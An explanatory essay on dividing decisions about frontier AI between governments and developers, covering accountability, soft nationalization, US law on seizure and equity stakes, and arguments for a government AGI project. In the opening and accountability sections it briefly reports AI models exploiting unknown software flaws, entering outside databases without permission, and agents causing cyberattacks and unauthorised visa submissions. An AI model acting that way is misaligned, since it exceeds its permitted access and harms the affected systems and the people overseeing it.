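# Public oversight of privately developed AGI: how government and company roles might be divided

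## What has to be decided, and who decides it now

Public oversight of privately developed AGI raises the question of which decisions about very capable AI systems belong to a government, which belong to the company that builds them, and which neither should make alone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies word the goal differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), an Apollo Research study, quotes OpenAI's version, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and a more modest one from Google DeepMind, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system could meet DeepMind's description but not OpenAI's, which would matter a good deal if a statute or contract depended on whether the system counted as AGI.

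Most present rules and disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so the developer, meaning the company that trains a frontier model and holds its weights, has practical control at first over what happens to it. The developer can also use the model before anyone else does. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", for example to write the company's own code or to help design its next model. They expect developers to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them.

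Until recently, these questions mainly occupied specialists and scenario writers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the change to early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out publicly over military uses of Anthropic's models. By November, *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), could cite documented cases of what had been hypothetical a year before: models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had entered outside databases without permission. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) added apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. Officials also had to act before anyone had settled who had the authority to do so, as when the federal government had Anthropic restrict access to its Fable 5 model. Some people want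 the matter settled within months. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says AI systems might do essentially all the work of developing their successors as soon as the summer of 2027. He writes as an advocate and the date is very uncertain, but a legislature that wants rules in place beforehand would have to act before knowing whether he is right.

### Eight decisions

"Control of AI" covers at least eight separate decisions. They run roughly in the order of a model's life.

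1. Whether to train a model at all, and how far AI systems may take over the work of building it.
2. What safety standard the model must meet: which dangers count, and how much risk is tolerable.
3. Who tests the model against that standard, and with how much access.
4. Whether the developer may use the model internally.
5. Whether and when to release it to anyone outside.
6. Who may use it, and for what.
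7. When to shut it down, and on whose order.
8. Who bears the cost if it does harm.

A government could take over some of these decisions and leave the rest, and the combination matters. Officials who could only forbid releases would have no control over a model that its developer used only internally. A company that lost the right to set its own safety standard might still choose all its customers. An official who can order a shutdown needs to hear of trouble in time, which depends on who does the testing and whom the testers tell.

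### Who makes them in the United States

As of late 2026, the developer makes nearly all of these decisions. No company needs a license to begin a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to give the government safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. The order gave officials no veto, and President Trump later revoked it.

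Developers also write their own safety standards, though some states now require them to publish these. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025, developers of large models must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. An incident counts as catastrophic if it kills at least 50 people, involves a chemical or biological weapon, or causes losses above $1 billion through theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Illinois and New York have similar laws. In this approach, which Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify", the companies, which have much of the expertise, design the safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. In November a panel advising Newsom proposed that the state set its own baseline,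 as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported, but the legislature has not yet acted on it.

Outsiders test models largely by invitation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to voluntary evaluations by a federal body, CAISI. In September, California enacted a scheme to certify private "independent verification organizations" to examine models, and the November panel wants to make such examinations compulsory. Outsiders can see even less of how companies use models internally. Before SB 53 passed, Stix and colleagues judged that governance of internal use "appears absent".

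The federal government has come closer to intervening in the release of models than in any other decision. Trump's June 2026 executive order creates a voluntary 30-day pathway for officials to examine a model before release, without requiring a license or clearance. Several executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access whether or not the rules require it. The Cairo Review concludes that it "remains unclear" who has the authority to release, delay or restrict a frontier model. In practice, a developer may release a model unless someone stops it, and no statute clearly identifies who has the authority to do so.

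Developers choose their customers and write the terms of use. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model from the general public but offered it to selected technology companies and to organizations responsible for critical software. Developers also control whether a model is shut down. California currently has no power to halt a dangerous model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Governor Newsom has drafted legislation to create that power and wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

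Courts will decide who pays for harm, so this is the one decision made mainly outside the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

The federal government has mostly left this arrangement alone. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. That account follows the governor's office and shares its hostility to Trump, but the administration's own conduct fits the claim. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in October the White House declared that notifying the government of incidents and remedying the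 harm was "not optional", only weeks after the president had endorsed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* identified no mechanism for monitoring compliance and no penalty for ignoring the demand.

A handful of public bodies come up again and again:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models, by agreement with their developers.
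- The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump created it on October 4, 2026, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)
- The Justice Department has a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own, which coordinates investigations and lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.
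- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models and does research on their risks.
- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### Oversight, control and ownership

People who argue about these decisions often use "oversight", "control" and "ownership" interchangeably. Oversight is the power to see what a developer does, judge it and demand changes, without running the company. Control is the power to make the decisions, whoever owns the company. Ownership is legal title to the company or its shares, which may or may not bring control.

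Suppose a developer has finished a model and plans to launch it. An inspector who can read the test results and demand a fix has oversight. An official who can forbid the launch has control over release, even if the government owns no shares. A public fund with 5 percent of the shares has ownership, but it may well get no advance notice of the launch.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company through a sovereign wealth fund, which could pay returns directly to Americans. VandeHei and Allen call the plan preliminary and think it would probably need approval from Congress. The fund would share out money but would not, by itself, give the public a say over testing or release. The government can also gain more control over a company without any change in ownership, which commentators call soft nationalization.

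### Three senses of "responsible"

In October, Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." "Responsible" could mean that the company must prevent and repair the damage, that it must answer for what happened, or that it must pay.

Clayton was referring to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. By his account in MeriTalk, the government told Anthropic to help the affected bodies, patch their systems and stop it happening again, which is responsibility as a task. He also wanted a process for reporting incidents, which is part of answering for them. Neither demand determines who pays. Bonta's suit against OpenAI concerns legal liability, so it is mostly about the third sense.

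Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different parties. An outside auditor may be responsible for testing a model, the developer's chief executive may have to answer to a legislature if nobody runs the test, and an insurer or the victim may bear the loss. Confusion between these terms is older than AI. Mark Bovens writes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese have no word that distinguishes accountability from responsibility.

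### A test for accountability

The second sense is accountability, or having to answer for one's conduct. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes two uses of the word: as a virtue, for which an organization is praised when it behaves well, and as a mechanism, through which somebody can make the organization answer for its conduct. A company could have the virtue without the mechanism, but its good conduct would then last only as long as its managers wished.

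Bovens's 2007 article defines the mechanism as a relationship between two parties, an actor and a forum. He breaks it into seven elements, which fit into a test with four parts:

1. Actor: an identifiable person or organization whose conduct is in question.
2. Forum: a specific person or body to which the actor must give its account, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.
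3. Explanation and questioning: the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgment.
4. Consequences: the actor may face some result, good or bad, depending on that judgment.

The responsible actor can be hard to identify because so many people contribute to a decision in a large organization that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organization, its head, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to his or her part. Actors face the opposite problem, which Bovens calls many eyes, because legislators, courts, auditors, professional bodies and interest groups may all want an account, and each will judge it by different criteria.

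He is fairly permissive about the third part. The obligation to explain can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so a voluntary scheme can still count as accountability. He is stricter about consequences. The forum need not impose any, but they must be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Consequences can include a fine, a forced resignation, a veto or a ruined reputation, and the body that imposes them need not be the one that asked the questions. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement, quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen's point that accountability also involves "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning". A forum without the staff or expertise to follow a developer's answers may be unable to hold the developer to account in practice.

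Transparency, consultation and control all differ from accountability. A developer that publishes its safety framework has informed the public, but it has not accounted to anyone unless a particular body can question it about the document. Consultation gathers opinions before a decision is made, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens uses "control" more broadly than it is used here, to mean any way of directing conduct, including orders, laws and financial incentives. A ban on releasing a certain kind of model, for example, would direct a company's conduct without requiring the company to explain anything.

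Bovens had European public institutions in mind, but his definition does not require the actor to be public. Its four parts apply to the company that built a model as well as to an agency that orders it shut down, even though a company owes its existence to investors rather than voters and can claim trade secrecy.

The October demand for incident reports shows how the test works. In the visa case, the actor was Anthropic and the forum was the Super Intelligence Force. The company told the Force that the activity had stopped and published a report confirming several incidents. Officials pressed it to make repairs, so there was at least some explanation and some exchange. The demand was weaker on consequences. A company that kept quiet would risk embarrassment if the incident came out later, which Bovens would count as a consequence, but the administration had announced no penalty.

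## Ownership and control: the steps between regulation and nationalization

If requests and embarrassment prove too weak, a government can use stronger powers, the most drastic of which is to take over the company. Nationalization, in the strict sense, means that the state acquires a private company or its assets, by purchase, statute or force, and then normally controls them. The word covers several powers that different parties can hold. Owners collect profits and usually vote on who sits on the board, while managers decide what the staff work on. At a frontier developer, there are also the powers to hold the model weights, decide on release and choose the users. The Cairo Review treats these last three powers as the real subject of the debate, and formal seizure as only "the outer edge of a broader continuum".

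American governments have sometimes held one of these powers without the others. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills, but the companies kept title to them, and the companies' presidents kept managing the mills under federal orders. In 2025 the government did the reverse with the chipmaker Intel, paying $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the common stock without getting a seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Trump also distinguishes owning shares from nationalization. In September he told interviewers he would not nationalize the leading AI companies. When they asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered "I might", according to Stan (2026), *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

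### Soft nationalization

Soft nationalization, in which officials gain control of AI developers through many separate measures, began as a prediction. The prediction is that federal officials will want more say over models as these come to matter for cyber operations, weapons and intelligence, and will probably add powers one at a time rather than set up a single state project like the Manhattan Project. Google, Microsoft and Meta have built AI into the rest of their businesses, so the government could not easily buy only their AI laboratories, and shareholders would fight the attempt. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition with the country's lead over China. If the prediction is right, they would turn to full ownership only as a last resort.

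The measures, or policy levers, come in milder and harsher forms.

| Lever | Milder form | Harsher form | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Resident inspectors, as at American nuclear plants | Officials on the board, or government approval of top executives | Early knowledge, then a say in daily decisions |
| Development | Notice of large training runs | A license for each run, or a ban | Power over whether a model comes to exist |
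| Customers and uses | Identity checks and reports of misuse | A state agency as sole distributor | Power over who gets a model, and for what |
| Computing power | A register of advanced chips | Rationing, or state ownership of data centers | A brake on every developer at once |
| Staff and research | Security clearances | Classified research and limits on travel or on working for rivals | Secrecy, and some hold over scarce experts |
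| Containment | Security standards for weights | A switch with which officials can stop a running system | Protection against theft, and an emergency power |

Officials could control most of the important decisions by combining a few of these measures. If they licensed training runs, approved large customers and required clearances for senior researchers, they would decide which models get built, who buys them and who works on them, while private shareholders still collected the profits.

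The term is too broad, because most of the milder measures it covers are ordinary regulation. Federal inspectors work full time at privately owned nuclear plants, and nobody says those plants have been nationalized. People who would accept incident reports or inspections may reject them under such an alarming name. A more useful way to classify each measure is by who makes the decision once it is in place. A duty to report a training run is only oversight because the company still decides whether to proceed, while a licensing requirement gives the government control over that decision.

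The Cairo Review puts the same powers into a sequence of four stages:

1. Visibility. Developers report incidents, disclose their large computing clusters and let officials evaluate their models.
2. Conditional permission. Officials have a say over some training runs, high-risk uses and the release of weights, and only trusted users get certain functions.
3. Operational integration. Laboratories do classified development, come to depend on defense contracts and reserve capacity for the government, which gives them priority for chips and power.
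4. Seizure. The state takes the company over, after the earlier measures have failed or a crisis has struck.

According to the article, four kinds of event could speed up the move toward greater government control: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a large advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on private models, or a Chinese breakthrough. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill on superintelligence includes the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which the article interprets as contingency planning.

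Events have not followed the sequence closely. Federal visibility still depends mostly on voluntary agreements, yet Anthropic already has engineers working inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations, which is part of the later stage of operational integration. The government can evidently come to rely on a developer before gaining any legal right to inspect it. The stages are therefore more useful for comparing degrees of control than for predicting the order of events.

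### What American law allows

Officials most often mention the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute. It lets the president order a company to accept a defense contract and fill it ahead of other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, such as by sending scarce chips to one laboratory before another. Willfully disobeying is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A separate part of the Act lets the government demand information, and President Biden relied on the Act for the reporting rules in his 2023 executive order.

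These powers have limits that matter for AI. To control the general civilian market in a material, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that he cannot otherwise meet defense needs without serious disruption. The priority power does not reach contracts of employment, so an order that binds a laboratory cannot make its researchers stay. The Act also no longer provides for taking ownership. The 1950 version let the government requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

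It is also unclear whether the Act could force a developer to change a model, a question the Pentagon raised in February 2026 when it threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. An order for a model that the company already sells resembles an order for steel. A version retrained to drop its refusals would be a new product, and *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, points out that the government's power to compel new products is doubtful even for ventilators and masks. jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory, disclaims legal expertise, but the distinction between existing and new products seems sensible.

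The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually market value, for property it takes. This makes nationalization expensive but does not forbid it. CoinGape reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion this autumn, roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

The Takings Clause protects more than buildings and servers. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, but that a company has no claim if it submits data to an agency under rules that already set out how the agency might use them. A statute that requires developers to submit test results in future is therefore easier to defend in court than a sudden demand for their weights. The government also usually owes nothing when regulation merely makes a business less valuable. Courts consider the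 size of the loss, investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and companies seldom win. This difference in cost gives a government a strong reason to prefer control to ownership.

The other constraint is on who can order a takeover. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 because he feared that a strike would cut off supplies for the war in Korea. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Five years earlier, Congress had considered authorizing seizures to settle strikes and had decided against it. In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest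 when he acts with Congress's authorization and weakest when he acts against its will.

A president who sent officials to take over an AI laboratory would thus need a statute. Congress has authorized seizure in some narrow circumstances, such as when a manufacturer refuses to fill certain military orders, but nobody has used such a provision against an AI developer. jhallard's assumption that a sufficiently motivated government "can change the rules" is fair for Congress, which could pass a seizure law and pay for the seizure, but much less safe for a president acting alone.

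### Shares, votes and vetoes

Buying shares avoids most of these problems, because the owners agree to it. Under Altman's proposal, OpenAI would donate a 5 percent stake to the government, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). He first suggested the idea to the administration in early 2025. On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was not in talks. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants to put the shares in investment accounts for American children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, prefers a sovereign wealth fund.

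Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to hold a far larger stake, with voting rights. His bill, introduced on June 18, would levy a one-time tax equal to half the equity of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, payable in stock. TAG24 put the fund's value at $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The tax is also a way around the Takings Clause, since courts do not ordinarily treat taxes as takings, though the companies would surely argue that this levy is in fact a seizure.

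In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposes giving the government voting shares and "equal representation" on each board. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund holding the shares, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, such as a risky launch put to the board, but it could not force through a safety program that the other half opposed. The bill has almost no chance of passing, and critics note that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders admires, holds no more than 10 percent of any public company.

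A state can get a veto for much less through a golden share, which carries special rights out of all proportion to its financial value. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel, the Trump administration made its approval conditional on a veto over certain corporate decisions, and has since used it to keep a plant in Illinois open, according to Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion piece hostile to OpenAI's plan. China takes golden shares in its large technology companies, which give the Communist Party special voting power and vetoes. The piece warns that OpenAI's donation would end the same way, whatever the company's intentions, because politicians will interfere once a decision becomes controversial. France used even its ordinary stake in the carmaker Renault to prevent plant closures.

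The examples support that warning only in part. In the French and U.S. Steel cases, governments used the rights they had. The Intel stake is nearly twice the size of the one OpenAI has discussed, but it came without a board seat. The votes and vetoes attached to a proposed stake therefore matter more than its percentage.

### A hard pair

Suppose Congress is choosing between two laws. One would give a public fund a 5 percent non-voting stake in every frontier developer. The other would give officials access to every new model 30 days before release. Many people would call the share plan partial nationalization and the access rule light regulation.

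Their effects on the eight decisions set out earlier are almost the opposite. The shares would not directly change any of them. The access rule would make officials part of the testing and give them a month's notice of each release. This is technically oversight, because the company could still go ahead. But a month is long enough to threaten a contract, go to court or call the chief executive, and the Fable 5 case suggests that officials can get their way without a clear legal power. A compulsory version of the 30-day pathway in the June 2026 executive order would come close to control if officials also had the legal power to act on their findings.

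The details could still change this ranking. An access rule tied to release would not cover models kept for internal use. Nonvoting shares can also affect the government's own behavior. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion, so a safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund $7 billion.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, worries most about this conflict of interest. A government that owns part of a company may hesitate to investigate it, break it up or make it pay for harm. He would accept small stakes if a separate fund held them, with voting rights capped or suspended, and if the law ruled out favors in procurement, liability or safety regulation. The fund would help if it were independent of regulators, but elected officials would still know that a tough decision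 might shrink a dividend their voters expected. A passive stake therefore gives the state no control over a developer and may weaken the state's oversight.

### Does a state need ownership at all?

Those who expect soft nationalization often go further and claim that control without ownership gives a state everything it needs. The Cairo Review comes close to this when it describes authority, rather than ownership, as the key battleground. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

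1. What a state needs from frontier AI is power over particular decisions, such as release, military use and the security of weights.
2. The law can give officials that power while the company stays private.
3. Officials can use the power without ruining the company.
4. Ownership would add a great deal of cost and little else.

The claim about needs is right for safety and defense, since a ban on a dangerous release works equally well whoever owns the shares. The claim is less convincing for other public aims. A state that wants a share of the profits needs some right to them, though an ordinary tax would provide it. A state that wants a laboratory to pursue different research will struggle to achieve this by regulation, because rules work better for stopping a company from doing something than for giving it a new purpose.

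Congress could probably require licenses, inspections and emergency shutdowns, but it has not done so. Existing statutes give the government much less power, and an order to alter a model's behavior might also raise constitutional objections. The premise that the law can provide the power is therefore mostly a claim about what Congress could do.

The third premise is the weakest. jhallard imagines the Pentagon using a priority order to get one of Anthropic's existing models, which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. Officials then ask for the latest version and find that it refuses some military tasks because of how the company trained it. After a legal fight, the company has to produce a version without those refusals, which takes twice as long as usual. A few senior safety researchers leave, taking knowledge that nobody had written down. Investors start to worry about political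 risk, so the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees its loans and asks for board seats in return. Security clearances then divide the staff and slow the work, and officials end up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This is a thought experiment, and no laboratory has gone through it. The strongest evidence for it is Meta, which hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, as of early 2026, had still not rejoined the leaders. If Meta could not reproduce a successful team with money, a government may not be able to do it by giving orders. The same difficulty counts against nationalization, perhaps more heavily, since researchers could leave a state-owned laboratory too. jhallard also concedes that the staff's bargaining power may not last. Once AI systems do most of the research, a laboratory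 might depend on 15 executives instead of 200 researchers, and governments know how to put pressure on executives.

The Takings Clause makes government ownership expensive, but an owner can decide whatever the law and contracts leave open, which a list of legal powers does not allow. This matters because AI keeps producing situations that nobody drafted for. Broad emergency powers would fill some of the gap, but they would give officials much more discretion. On balance, control is usually better than ownership for safety and defense, though it may not be enough for everything the public might reasonably want.

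### How China steers its laboratories

China is the closest existing example of control without ownership. Its leading AI laboratories are mostly private or partly private, and The Cairo Review calls the government's approach to them "state steering". Officials can influence the laboratories through Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules and the compulsory registration of models. They also use state purchasing, partnerships with state-owned enterprises and the allocation of computing power. Because the government has all these means of control, it has little reason to seize a laboratory.

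Beijing also has a good reason to hold back. A laboratory that answered mainly to bureaucrats could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers. The article finds signs of this concern in policy documents that stress pay reform, movement of staff between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. Beijing might go further if an indispensable laboratory resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, or if there were a threat of war over Taiwan. Even then, the article predicts tighter licensing, a stronger party presence inside companies and compulsory government access before any formal takeover.

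This is one analyst's reading of official documents and habits, and it would be hard to confirm from outside. It suggests that a state can direct private developers for years without owning them. It is less informative about whether the United States could copy the method, because American steel companies took their president to court and won within two months, while Chinese firms have no comparable protection against the party. The Cairo Review warns that supervision could slowly stifle China's laboratories, while the United States may supervise too little until a crisis brings a rushed and legally improvised intervention.

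### The case for taking over failed laboratories

The most developed recent argument for outright nationalization applies only if the companies fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) doubt that the two companies can ever be profitable. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, while open-source and Chinese competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. The products are still useful to the public, so if investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to "catch the companies as they fall".

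One proposal would split each company in two. A public body like the national laboratories would develop models under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the computing infrastructure. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories. The public models would be open, would not promote brands for advertisers' money and would be trained only on properly licensed data. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

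The timing would limit compensation, because a bankrupt company is cheap. But it also invites Kalash's objection that public ownership can become a "backdoor bailout", in which investors keep the gains from good years and taxpayers take on the losses. Schneier and Sanders can answer that investors would get nothing. A harder problem is that if models lose their value within months, as they say, the government would mainly be acquiring the staff, who would face a large pay cut. Some would accept it for the sake of the mission, as OpenAI's first researchers did when the company was a nonprofit, but the plan depends on enough of them doing so. The plan's condition has not been met either. About a month after the essay appeared, OpenAI was looking for investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

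### The case against government control

Adam Thierer rejects the whole range of proposals in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, rather than the gradual regulatory control described above. His central argument is that nobody knows in advance which AI designs, products or companies will work, and that people find out through market competition. He argues that a government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms to support, which technical approaches to fund and which uses to favor. Political decisions would replace this trial and error, and fewer new ideas would be tried. Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

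This is a serious objection to Senator Sanders's commission, whose members would judge company decisions. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defends the senator's plan partly by arguing that AI models learn from everything people have written, so the public deserves payment. That may justify a share of the money, but it does not answer Thierer's point about who should choose the technology, and a tax could raise the money without voting rights in the companies.

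The argument is much weaker against a passive stake. A fund that held the same small percentage of every frontier developer, with no votes, would not have to pick a winner or a technical design. The fund would still be unfair to smaller firms if investors took the government's shareholding as a promise of rescue, which is why Kalash wants the law to rule out rescues. Thierer's alternative also allows more public control than his title suggests. A rule that every developer above a certain size must let officials test its models is a generally applicable regulation, and his argument from discovery gives no reason to reject it unless the testing became so slow or arbitrary that officials were in effect deciding which models reached the market.

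## Should a government or a company run the development of AGI?

Under general rules of the kind Thierer would accept, companies would go on building the models. Some people think the state should run the work itself, as it ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs. The recent debate started with *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a program.

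In March 2026, Futurism reported Altman's remark that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, though he did not think this very likely on the current trajectory. He offered this as a long-held hunch rather than an argument. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, claims that OpenAI and Anthropic want the government involved so that it will shield them from copyright lawsuits and steady their finances. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reported the accusation but noted that neither Altman nor Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had mentioned nationalization in their recent proposals. A government project could be a good idea even if the companies had selfish reasons to want one.

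### The case for a government project

Aschenbrenner presents his essay mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks that a government project is the least bad option. Spelled out, his argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will have decisive military weight.
2. Private companies cannot keep its weights from a determined rival state.
3. Competition will push companies to neglect safety.
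4. Only a democratic state has the legitimacy to decide how to use such power.
5. Regulating private developers will not solve these problems.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Nobody can test that forecast yet, but the military already relies on frontier models, so it is safe to say that they matter for defense. But states often leave militarily important work to companies. Boeing, for example, built the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. AI also has a mass market, which the bomb never had. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that about three-quarters of American adults use AI tools at least occasionally. Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that private companies developed them after the state had done the early work. With AI, however, the companies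 came first, so a government project would have to take products away from existing customers or, more plausibly, confine itself to the newest models and leave older ones on the market.

Aschenbrenner argues that China could steal the model weights, which would make every other American precaution pointless. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders cannot check this, but companies that grow fast and sell to the public are hard to defend against a foreign state. Governments have a mixed security record as well. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and in 2015 the US government found that hackers had copied its background-check records on more than 21 million people.

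Aschenbrenner needs to show only that a state would protect AGI from theft better than a company would, and it probably would. A state can vet and monitor staff, guard data centers and use its own spies to learn what rivals are planning. But it could do all this without running the laboratory. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a research note for the think tank Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) see no reason in principle why Washington could not secure several private projects, or require the companies to meet very high standards themselves, though they note that they are not security experts. Defense contractors already accept clearances and inspections, so the danger of theft is a good reason for heavy state involvement in security but gives little reason for the state to manage research.

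The argument from competition is better. A company that stops to investigate a worrying test result may lose customers to one that does not. If the United States were well ahead, Aschenbrenner would want it to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, but a single company could not do this safely unless the others did the same. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that leaders of frontier companies are now calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, which partly supports his argument.

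The same article describes President Trump resisting a slowdown because he fears China will gain an advantage. A government project under his administration might therefore go faster than the companies want to. Aschenbrenner says the country needs the government in charge regardless of the administration, but this is hard to accept if the purpose of government control is caution. State monopolies also cut corners under pressure. NASA had no American rival in human spaceflight when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite objections from a contractor's engineers.

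Aschenbrenner's argument about legitimacy is the hardest to dismiss. He thinks that if private companies built superintelligence, a chief executive might be able to overthrow the government. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, reaches a similar view from the left and treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. The companies' own safeguards are recent, and Aschenbrenner writes that they "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means that OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023 but he returned within days.

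Public control of AGI does not necessarily require the state to build it. Congress could reserve the most serious decisions about AI for elected officials and leave development to private companies, much as Boeing makes bombers but doesn't choose when to use them. The analogy is imperfect because Boeing hands over the aircraft, whereas an AI developer keeps the weights and can use a model before anyone outside the company knows what it can do. American companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. Under that precedent, the government would control the weights of the strongest models, even if companies did the research.

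A government project would also have to earn its legitimacy. Most of Congress, and even the vice president, knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat that and suggests that the Senate confirm the senior officials of a government AGI project.

His argument depends heavily on his last premise, that regulation would fail. He accepts that regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but he expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and make years of progress in months. He imagines officials deciding, from ambiguous safety measurements, whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. No rulebook would settle that decision, and he compares the task to fighting a war. But a regulator with emergency powers could also act fast, and a government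 project would need people who understood the measurements, most of whom work for the companies.

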